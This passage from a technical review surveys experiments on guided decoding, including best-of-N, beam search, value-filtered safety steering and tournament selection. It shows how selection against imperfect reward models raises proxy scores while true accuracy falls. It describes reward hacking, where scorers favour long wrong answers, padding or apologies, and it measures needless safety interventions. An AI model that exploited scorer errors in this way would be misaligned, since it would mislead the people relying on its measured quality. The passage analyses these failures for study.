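Guidance favours any token that raises the value model's score, whether the increase comes from better text or from the model's error. If the same model is then used to evaluate the text, increases caused by its errors will look like improvements.

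Rezk and colleagues measured the effect by using each reward model to compare the titles it guided with unguided ones. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model.

| Scorer | Guided title preferred by its own scorer | Change in ROUGE-1 from guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 100.0% | −0.3 |
| Global reward model | 99.9% | +1.6 |
| Global reward model, averaged over tokens | 97.2% | −11.1 |
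| LoRE | 72.9% | +1.6 |
| VPL | 50.1% | −8.6 |

The version of the global model that averages its score over tokens gave its own titles the higher score 97% of the time, although they were much further from what the authors had written. LoRE and the ordinary global model improved word overlap equally, but one appeared far more successful when each was judged by its own score. Self-scoring is still a useful check that guidance raises the score it is meant to raise. VPL's guidance did not do this on most prompts, which points to a fault in how the method applies the score.

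A second judge helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. A second reward model trained on the same preferences may share the first one's errors, as the members of an ensemble can. Ma and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter language model as a judge and gave it a list of what each user wanted, which the reward models did not have. It agreed with human raters about which answer was better in 97.5% of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs. But each pair contrasts an answer that covers the user's points with one written to avoid them. The 16 candidates in their best-of-N test are probably harder to tell apart, because they all came from the same half-billion-parameter model under the same instructions.

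Human ratings avoid errors shared between models, but detecting small differences takes many votes. Frick and colleagues collected about 2,000 comparisons per model, which left each model's score uncertain by about 10 points on the Arena scale. The nine trained models spanned only 44 points, which means the best would win about 56% of its comparisons with the worst. Voters also respond to style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted for this, the scores' correlations with ranking accuracy on human preferences fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on questions with checkable answers did not change.

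Reference texts are easy to reuse, and the scorer's errors cannot change them. They work best where good answers resemble one another, as in short titles, and comparing outputs with them gives low scores to good responses that take another approach. They also stop being an independent test if developers use them to choose the guidance strength.

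## Experiments with wider search and stronger guidance

A developer can rely more on a scorer by drawing more candidates, keeping more branches in a search, or raising the guidance strength. All three normally raise the score. To test whether the text also improves, an experimenter has to vary one of them, keep the scorer fixed, and judge the output by a different measure.

### Overoptimization curves

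Asking people to judge thousands of selected responses would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its preferences served as training labels for smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A small model then chose responses by best-of-N, and the gold model scored the winners. As N increased, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. The curve they fitted is

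gain in gold score = d · (a − b · d), with d² = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d² is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of best-of-N from the base model, as given by the usual formula, and a and b are constants for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with N, the decline can be slow too. If the gain peaked at 100 candidates, it would fall to zero at about 5 million according to the formula. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

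More training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this effect in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained scorers on M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each reached with up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gain closely followed a + b · √(log M). Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Exponential reweighting of complete responses gave the same pattern.

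The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, since log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several tests. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so adding more labels per prompt might have a different effect.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of everyday instructions. Their gold model had learned from human preferences, and their scorers had only 44 million parameters. They trained the scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then used them to choose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some scorers, the gold score again rose and then fell as the number of responses grew. With others, it fell from the start, so the unguided base model did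 best.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the average true reward can change direction at most once as N grows. The theorem is too general as stated. If responses are good only when their scores lie between the 80th and 98th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, the chance that the highest-scoring candidate is good is 18% with one candidate, 71% with 10, about 10% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 100,000. A developer therefore can't be sure that a rise or fall in quality will continue as N grows.

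### Rising scores and falling accuracy in mathematics

When questions have known answers, the experimenter doesn't need a gold model. Huang and colleagues sampled about 20,000 responses to each GSM8K problem and applied best-of-N to random subsets. They used several base models and reward models, including OASST, which has 1.4 billion parameters. With OASST, accuracy rose with N and then fell, as the bounds for best-of-N predict, while the average score of the selected response continued to rise.

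The next table compares best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism, their cautious alternative. It gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from the base model.

| Base model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
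| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |

With the OASST reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses was worse than taking the first one. The same procedure was very effective with ARMO-RM, a larger reward model, and choosing more cautiously lost some of the gain on Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues plotted ARMO-RM's scores for one problem and found that the highest score went to a correct answer, so best-of-N would almost always answer that problem correctly given enough candidates.

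The table favours InferenceTimePessimism because it uses the best β for each case but keeps N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When the researchers also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well.

*From Curiosity to Caution* reports larger losses with OASST and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On MATH-500 it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%.

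In one of the paper's examples, OASST ranked a wrong answer first among 1,000 responses. The problem says that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and asks for the difference between Raymond and David. Raymond does 200 pounds and David 100, so the answer is 100. The top-ranked response works through four numbered steps, but takes half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and arrives at 50. It also leaves out the marker that the prompt requires before the final answer. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution ranked 976th of 1,000.

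Long, confident wrong answers of this kind are more likely to turn up among hundreds of candidates than among a few. Formatting may account for much of the fall on BigBench-Hard, because many of its questions are multiple-choice and random guessing should score well above 1.7%.

### Beam search against repeated sampling

Best-of-N chooses once, at the end, while beam search chooses after every step. If beam search discards a step by mistake, it also loses every solution that would have followed from it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests how much this matters by comparing beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently and uses no scorer.

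Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve problems from GSM8K and from the harder MATH set. From each model they trained value models on final answers and process reward models on the step labels in Math-Shepherd, a public dataset. The search kept b partial solutions at each step, extended each in eight ways, and finished with b complete solutions. They compared these with b independent samples, measuring the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the b solutions. They call this share coverage, but it is different from the coverage coefficient in the regret bounds.

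With a single solution, search with a process reward model beat repeated sampling on GSM8K by over 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search with a value model fell behind repeated sampling at only four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Each number is search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points.

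| Test problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
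| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The loss generally grew with difficulty, although search should help most on hard problems. It also grew when the training data contained no problems of the tested level. For value models, the loss at 32 solutions rose from 19.3 to 25.8 points at level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 at level 5. The process reward models lost only 1 to 2 points more, which could easily be chance with about 130 test problems per level. Yu and colleagues removed the tested level from the base model's training as well as the scorer's, so some of the increase may come from the base model.

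The process reward models did worse than the value models on MATH, possibly because their data, Math-Shepherd, has noisy labels and no labels for some steps.

Search continued to solve more problems as b increased, but repeated sampling improved faster, even though it used less computation for the same number of finished solutions. When Yu and colleagues instead kept eight partial solutions and increased the number of candidates at each step, performance did not improve and sometimes fell.

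Counting a problem as solved if any of 32 answers is right favours repeated sampling, because independent solutions contain different mistakes. If each sample has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of 32 is right 97% of the time, but a user who can't check the answers and picks one at random is right only 10% of the time. Suppose a search returns 32 copies of the right answer on 60% of problems and 32 copies of a wrong one on the rest. It scores only 60% on this measure but gives the user a right answer six times as often. The measure suits tasks such as theorem proving, where a program can check every attempt, but is a poor fit for preference tasks, which usually have no such check and where replies differ in quality by degrees.

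### Discarded valid paths

Yu and colleagues then examined why search with a value model failed, using runs that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They had the base model complete every candidate four times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as valid if any of its completions reached the right answer. They blamed a failure on generation if some step produced no valid candidate, and on selection if a step produced valid candidates but the scorer kept none of them.

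| Problems and base model | Failures due to selection |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeekMath | 88.6% |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 83.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeekMath | 80.0% |
| MATH, Mistral | 77.1% |
| Level 4, absent from training, DeepSeekMath | 84.3% |
| Level 5, absent from training, DeepSeekMath | 81.2% |

These failures were most common when few of the candidates were valid. In a separate test of the first step alone, Yu and colleagues generated up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the share of problems with at least one valid first step rose, but the share in which the scorer kept a valid one barely rose, levelled off or even fell.

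The percentages in the table probably overstate the scorer's part, because a few completions are a noisy test of validity. Suppose all 64 candidates have the same 2% chance of leading to the right answer. With four completions each, about 8% of the candidates would count as valid by luck. Any choice of eight would miss all the "valid" ones about half the time, and this would be counted as a selection failure even though no candidate was better than another. With the 16 completions used for MATH, this would happen at only about 8% of steps, so the MATH figures are more reliable.

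*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology question on which the program rejected a correct path by a narrow margin. The program selected a path that scored −3.0405 and gave the wrong answer over one that scored −3.0496 and gave the right answer. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections in biology.

### Random noise and systematic error

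The scorer in that example was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the base model. Dalal and colleagues compared it with a process reward model in beam searches that kept one to four paths and returned a single answer. Their test had 5,975 questions in ten subjects.

| Base model | Perplexity, 1 path | Perplexity, 4 paths | Process reward model, 1 path | Process reward model, 4 paths |
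|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The process reward model's gains fit with the early gains that Yu and colleagues found, since both come from searches that return one solution. Four paths may also be too few for this scorer to start doing harm. The losses with perplexity are uncertain, because each has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

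Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to random noise. If one of n candidates is right and the rest are wrong, the luckiest wrong candidate gets a bonus of about σ · √(2 log(n − 1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Once this bonus exceeds the true gap Δ between right and wrong, they expect search to do harm. The limit on useful candidates is then

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

At Δ = σ the limit is fewer than three candidates, and at Δ = 3σ it is 91.

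This explanation is incomplete. If every candidate has the same amount of independent noise, the right one still gets the top score more often than any particular wrong one, so choosing by score is never worse than choosing at random. The formula suggests harm because it assumes there is one right candidate no matter how many the search draws, so the share of right candidates falls as n grows. In real sampling, that share stays about the same. Gao and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the scorer's error are independent and both normally distributed, the expected true reward always rises with the score.

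Such noise can therefore flatten a curve but cannot make it fall. A fall requires errors related to the text, such as OASST's high scores for long, wrong solutions, or errors with a heavier tail than the true rewards. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 cases in which one path gave the right answer and four gave the wrong one, and a wrong path consistently had better perplexity than the right one. This shows why the scorer chose the wrong paths, but the comparison includes only failures, so it does not show how often good perplexity goes with a wrong answer.

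*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation (2026)* also found that the effect of width depends on the scorer. It kept four paths and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways. A process reward model trained on automatically generated labels did much worse than a value model, and its results varied more with the number of extensions.

### Fluency, length and diversity

The experiments so far measure quality by a gold score or a correct answer. Neither measure shows whether a reply has become repetitive, padded or hard to read. Khalaf and colleagues used soft best-of-N to vary guidance strength as well as N on their preference task, but they judged the results only by the gold model. Huang and colleagues ran a preference test on 128 AlpacaEval questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to separate best-of-N from InferenceTimePessimism.

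The clearest measurements of fluency come from *Commitment Before Realization (2026)*, which studied classifier-free guidance, a method that uses no reward model. The method compares a language model's predictions with and without a condition, such as a required sentiment, and exaggerates the difference. The paper measured fluency using GPT-2's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. In all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5 and 3.6 to 11.2 times higher at a weight of 4. On most tasks, strong guidance also met the condition less often, because the text overshot its target.

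Weak guidance, by contrast, made some of the text more fluent than no guidance did. In the sentiment task, perplexity fell from 84 to 31. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward (2026)* used a reward model to guide a system that answers questions about images, and found no marked loss of fluency at any strength it tested. How soon fluency suffers therefore depends on the method and the range of strengths. Low perplexity also doesn't prove that the writing is good, since a sentence repeated ten times is very predictable.

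Exponential reweighting can damage fluency because it can override the base model's probabilities, which keep the text grammatical. Suppose an ordinary next word has probability 0.5 and an odd one 0.001, but the value model rates the odd word 0.5 higher. At guidance strength 5, the ordinary word is still favoured by about 41 to 1, but at strength 20 the odd word is favoured by 44 to 1.

A similar calculation shows how replies become too long. Suppose the base model ends a reply with probability 0.8 and otherwise adds a sentence of reassurance, then repeats the choice. Without guidance, it adds 0.25 such sentences on average. If the value model rates each added sentence 0.3 higher than stopping, the average rises to 1.1 at strength 5 and 5.0 at strength 10. Every sentence may be fluent and polite, so a perplexity test would not detect the problem. Repetition can arise in the same way if the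 scorer rewards a phrase each time it appears.

Wider search can also reduce diversity, as it did in the bracket experiment of Rohatgi and colleagues. In beam search, all the surviving paths can descend from one early step. If that step contains a mistake, all the final solutions, even 32 of them, may be versions of the same wrong answer.

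## Experiments that try to limit the damage

If guidance fails because it magnifies small errors in the scores, a rule that responds less to small score differences should help, even with the same value model. If it fails because the value model is unreliable on unfamiliar text, penalising such text or training the model on it should help. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing part of a guided system, but several of their comparisons changed more than one thing at once.

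### Removing tokens below a threshold

Exponential reweighting changes the odds between any two tokens whose estimated values differ. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replaced it with a cutoff. In their work, the value of a prefix is the probability that the base model will finish it as a safe reply. The rule is

q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z if V(s + t) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

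where c is the threshold and Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With c = 0.5, the third token disappears and the others keep their ratio of 5 to 3, at 0.625 and 0.375. Raising the second value from 0.6 to 0.8 would change nothing.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the values are exact and some token passes the filter at every step, the filtered replies are at least as likely to be safe as the base model's. In practice, the program draws one token from the base model and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does.

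### How far an error can shift one choice

Suppose every estimated value is within η of the exact one. At guidance strength λ, exponential reweighting can then make a token's weight wrong by a factor of up to e^(λη) in either direction. The worst case overrates one group of tokens by η and underrates all the others by η. If the exact rule gives the group a probability of x, the faulty one gives it

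x · e^(λη) / (x · e^(λη) + (1 − x) · e^(−λη)).

The gap between this and x is largest at x = 1/(1 + e^(λη)). The denominator then equals 1, and the faulty probability is e^(λη)/(1 + e^(λη)). Subtracting x gives the largest possible total variation distance:

(e^(λη) − 1) / (e^(λη) + 1) = tanh(λη/2).

With an error of 0.1, the worst-case change in a group's probability is about 0.10 at strength 2, 0.46 at strength 10 and 0.99 at strength 50. At strength 10, this could raise a group's probability from 0.27 to 0.73. The formula covers only a single token, so errors can still build up over a response.

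An error affects the threshold rule only if it moves a token across the threshold. Let A be the base probability of tokens whose exact values are at the threshold or less than η above it, and B that of tokens no more than η below it. The worst-case distance is the larger of

A / Z and B / (Z − A + B).

If no token's value lies within 0.1 of the threshold, an error of 0.1 has no effect at any step. But suppose tokens with a value of 0.9 have a total base probability of 0.1, tokens at 0.55 have 0.6, and tokens at 0.45 have 0.3. With the threshold c at 0.5, the distance can reach 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86, far more than exponential reweighting could produce at strength 10. The damage to safety is smaller than one might expect from this distance, because any token the filter wrongly admits has a value at most 0.1 below the threshold.

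Both formulas compare a rule under faulty value estimates with the same rule under exact values, so they do not show which rule produces safer text. Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the value estimates at each step, with a standard deviation up to twice that of the estimates. They compared the filter with controlled decoding, which here means exponential reweighting over 40 sampled tokens. The table shows the percentage of harmless replies.

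| Dataset | Base model | Filter, no noise | Filter, strongest noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

The filter produced a higher share of harmless replies than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons across all the noise levels, but this doesn't show that it is less sensitive to error. Controlled decoding ran at a strength of 0.2, where an error of 1, the full range of the values, can change the probability of choosing a token by at most 0.10. Noise could therefore do it little harm, and its share of harmless replies fell less than the filter's on two of the three datasets. Each percentage has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so most of these declines are too small to measure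 reliably.

### A limit on needless interventions

An intervention is needless if the base model's reply would have been safe anyway. For a prompt on which the base model gives safe replies with probability p, Einbinder and colleagues prove that a filter with exact values interferes with at most this share of them:

(c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − p) / p).

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 replies, with p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, so that 900 are safe and 100 are not. The filter interrupts a reply when its value first falls below 0.5. Because the values are exact, fewer than half of the interrupted replies would have turned out safe, so the unsafe ones outnumber the safe ones. Since only 100 replies are unsafe, the filter interrupts at most 100 of the 900 safe replies, or 11%. Lowering c to 0.2 reduces the limit to 2.8%. On a risky prompt with p = 0.3, the formula gives more than 100% at c = 0.5, so it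 sets no limit.

The middle step of this argument does not hold for learned values, because an estimate below 0.5 need not mean that fewer than half of the replies are safe. If 900 of 1,000 replies with estimates below 0.5 are safe, the filter could interrupt all 900 along with the 100 unsafe ones. The value models in these experiments separated safe from unsafe replies well, with an AUROC of about 0.94 to 0.96, but their expected calibration error was between 0.13 and 0.20.

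### Setting the threshold from safe examples

Conformal calibration restores a limit by replacing the theoretical threshold with one measured on examples:

1. Collect n replies from the base model that a judge has labelled safe.
2. Record the lowest estimated value that each reply reaches.
3. Choose the highest threshold that leaves at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of these minimums below it, where α is the acceptable rate of needless interventions and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

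With 859 safe replies and α = 5%, 42 of the replies can fall below the threshold. The chance of interrupting a new safe reply is then at most 5%, however inaccurate the value model is. But a poor value model gives low values to many safe replies, so the threshold has to be low and more unsafe text passes.

The guarantee applies when new safe replies are exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning they come from the same mix of prompts and the same base model. If users begin to ask more medical questions, and the value model scores careful medical answers too low, the rate can exceed α. Even without such a change, α limits only the average rate. An average of 5% could be 1% on nine-tenths of the prompts and 41% on the rest.

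The guarantee also does not cover how many unsafe replies the filter prevents. The next table gives results on HH-RLHF as percentages, except for speed.

| Target rate α | Harmless replies | Helpful replies | Replies left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 61.7 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 57.4 |
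| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 44.7 |

When the filter was set to interrupt at most 5% of safe replies, the results were no safer than the base model's replies, 84% of which were harmless. Yet the filter changed about 17% of all replies, and interruptions of safe replies can account for only about 4 points of that. It must therefore have changed most of the unsafe replies without making the results safer overall. A low threshold permits many continuations that are nearly as risky as the one it blocked, and the filter, unlike VGB, cannot delete tokens it has already accepted. Einbinder and colleagues also show three cases in which the filter turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. Replies became substantially safer only at settings that allow the filter to interrupt a quarter or more of the safe replies.

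The filter kept replies closer to the base model's than controlled decoding, ARGS and a rejection-sampling method did, and its trade-off between helpfulness and safety was similar or better. The evaluation is partly circular because the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the training replies as safe or unsafe and judged the final ones. The researchers agreed with its judgments on 256 of 280 examples. If the model fails to detect some type of harm, that harm will be missing from both the training labels and the results.

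### Lower scores for unfamiliar responses

The threshold rule does nothing about responses that the scorer badly overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* addresses those by treating them as unfamiliar. Its method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the base model. Its predictions should be poor on responses unlike those, so best-of-N subtracts a penalty:

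adjusted score = reward score − λ · (prediction error)².

The network learned only from responses to GSM8K problems and needed no labels. The table shows how the penalty changed accuracy, in per cent, in the paper's OASST tests with 512 candidates.

| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward score and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
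| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K. But selecting responses by the penalty alone worked nearly as well there and better on the other two sets, so on harder problems it was better to leave out OASST's scores. Most of the gain came from choosing typical responses.

The penalty may mainly detect bad formatting. On the laundry problem, OASST's top-ranked answer lacked the required marker, and the penalty moved it down to 996th of 1,000. It moved a properly formatted solution from 976th up to 1st. According to the paper, most responses to easier problems contain the right answer but some break the format, and the penalty filters those out. A simple check for the marker might therefore achieve part of the same gain.

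The choice of features also mattered. When the network had to predict the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, accuracy with 512 candidates on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. A design that nearly halved the prediction error, from 0.242 to 0.127, lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 80.2%. According to the paper, such a predictor also does well on unfamiliar responses and so no longer detects them.

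A proof shows that caution beats best-of-N, but it assumes that unusual features never make a response better. The proof treats responses as normally distributed points in a space of features. The true reward depends only on familiar directions in that space, while the learned reward also depends on unfamiliar ones. If the familiar and unfamiliar parts of the learned reward vary equally, best-of-N achieves 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best available true reward, while caution's share approaches 100% as N grows. The true reward under best-of-N still rises with N in this model, so the proof doesn't explain the fall in accuracy that the experiments found.

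Unusual responses are sometimes the best ones. A proof may use a shorter method than the base model normally tries, a good poem may differ from most poems, and a correct answer is unusual on a problem the base model nearly always gets wrong. InferenceTimePessimism limits how much the probability of any rare response can increase. Caution is less restrictive here, because a rare correct answer written in an ordinary way has familiar features and can escape the penalty. Caution probably does penalize original answers, and tests that score only the final answer give no credit for originality. The penalty also has no effect on familiar mistakes. If a reward model overrates padding that the base model often writes, padded responses are easy to predict and keep their high scores.

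Caution takes less computation than an ensemble of reward models. Its penalty takes about as much computation as the reward score, and training its network required at most 5,000 examples.

### Retraining on guided text

Developers can also train the value model on unfamiliar text instead of avoiding that text. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this with a method they call iterative value refinement. They first train a value model on four base-model responses per prompt, using the same regression as in controlled decoding. They then use it to guide new responses, score those with the same reward model, and train the value model again.

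Zhou and colleagues had the base model finish each training response, which kept the rewards valid for the base model's value function. Liu and colleagues let the guided model write the whole response, so their value model learns to estimate a prefix's value if guidance continues. That estimate is useful for a search that stays guided, but exponential reweighting requires a different quantity to reach its exact target.

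The results support the view that value models fail partly because of their training data. On summaries, reward fell for three older methods once guidance moved the text beyond a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.4 from the base model. The new method reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, where the others stayed below 3.2. The same reward model labeled the training data and scored the results, so differences between its scores and human judgments cannot explain the older methods' decline.

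The table isolates the second round of training, using a beam search over blocks of tokens. The numbers are average rewards.

| Task | ARGS | First round only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.55 | 4.25 | 4.3 |
| Dialogue | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The second round helped noticeably on dialogue but hardly at all on summaries. A third round on dialogue raised the reward only to 3.15. The second round's gain probably didn't come from extra data alone, because sampling five base-model responses per prompt instead of four made little difference.

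GPT-4 preferred the refined method's dialogue replies to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for replies guided by the best older value model. This adds to the evidence from the reward model's scores. But the comparison doesn't include a version with only the first round of training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retraining on guided text.

Refinement cannot correct the reward model, because every new label comes from it. More accurate values can even make the text worse. This could happen with the earlier reward model, which overrates apologetic replies by 0.6, if the alternative is a direct answer that it scores correctly.

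| Measure | Apology | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average reward-model score | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Value model before refinement | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Value model after refinement | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Before refinement, the value model's error happens to cancel part of the reward model's error, so guidance leads to the direct answer. After refinement, the value model predicts the reward model's scores perfectly, so guidance leads to the apology. SP-PRM has a similar limit because it relies on a second reward model to check its labels. Only new judgements from people or another independent source can correct this kind of mistake.

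Liu and colleagues estimate that their method needs half the training computation of DPO but eight times that of the older value models. This computation grows with each round. During generation, guidance still chooses only among the base model's continuations, so refinement cannot supply good text that the base model would almost never produce.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Picking the highest score lets a tiny error decide between two nearly tied candidates. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, compare the candidates in pairs instead. A 3-billion-parameter model proposes seven versions of the next step, and three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. After combining the scores, the system treats each comparison as a match. Apart from a term for fluency, candidate i beats candidate j with probability

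Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where μ is a candidate's score, σ is its estimated uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores differ by 1 and both uncertainties are 1, the better candidate wins 76% of the time. If both uncertainties are 3, it wins 59%. After five rounds of matches, the system draws the next step at random, favouring candidates with high ratings and scores.

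Karmakar and colleagues prove that with this kind of selection, the choice probabilities change at most in proportion to the error in the scores. When the top-scoring candidate is always picked, the choice can switch completely once the error exceeds half the gap between the top two scores. The stability depends on the random draw and doesn't require pairing. Drawing candidates with probability proportional to exp(score/8), without any matches, is also stable, and by the tanh formula, errors of up to 1 could shift those probabilities by at most 0.06. Pairing cancels only errors that all the candidates share, so if a scorer overrates refusals, a refusal will still win too many of its matches.

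Across 840 responses, a language-model judge gave the system a combined score of 0.797 for quality, safety and honesty, compared with 0.750 for the base model, 0.742 for best-of-N and 0.685 for ARGS. Some of this lead may come from the smaller model that proposed the steps, since the baseline text came from a different model.

In a test on 125 prompts that held the candidates fixed, judged toxicity fell by 47%, from 0.089 to 0.047. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.007 to 0.079. Highly toxic replies fell from nine (7.2%) to four (3.2%). The baseline also ran a tournament, but it always gave the match to the higher-scoring candidate and left the scores out of the final draw, so the 47% doesn't measure the advantage of pairing over choosing the top score.

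Putting the three scorers on a common scale had a larger effect. Without this step, the combined score fell from 0.741 to 0.524 on a smaller set of prompts. The honesty scorer's ratings varied much less than the others', so under equal weights it would have had about 9% of the influence instead of a third. Ranking accuracy cannot detect this kind of scale error. But removing the step also let the tournament ratings outweigh the scores in the final draw, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop each effect caused.

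This scoring slows generation. The full system produced 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the base model and 4.1 for ARGS.

### Uncertainty estimates unrelated to error

Swiss-Knife estimates each scorer's uncertainty from the probability that the scorer, itself a language model, gives to its most likely next token. A scorer that gives one token a high probability therefore has low uncertainty, even if its rating of the text is wrong. To test whether these estimates help, Karmakar and colleagues ran the system with the real estimates, with the same estimates shuffled among the candidates, and with all estimates set to zero.

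| Comparison | Difference in combined quality and safety |
|---|---|
| Real minus shuffled | −0.009 |
| Shuffled minus zero | +0.025 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.049) |
| Real minus zero | +0.016 |

Assigning each uncertainty to the right candidate, which would identify the unreliable scores, brought no measurable benefit. Having some uncertainty did help, probably because it makes the matches less decisive when scores are close.

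Karmakar and colleagues had predicted this pattern for any uncertainty estimate that is unrelated to the actual error in the scores. They measure that relationship by the rank correlation between a candidate's uncertainty and the size of its error, but they didn't calculate it here and instead argue that it must be near zero. With 125 prompts, the test could also have missed a small benefit from the real estimates. If their explanation is right, replacing every estimate with the same fixed number should work just as well.
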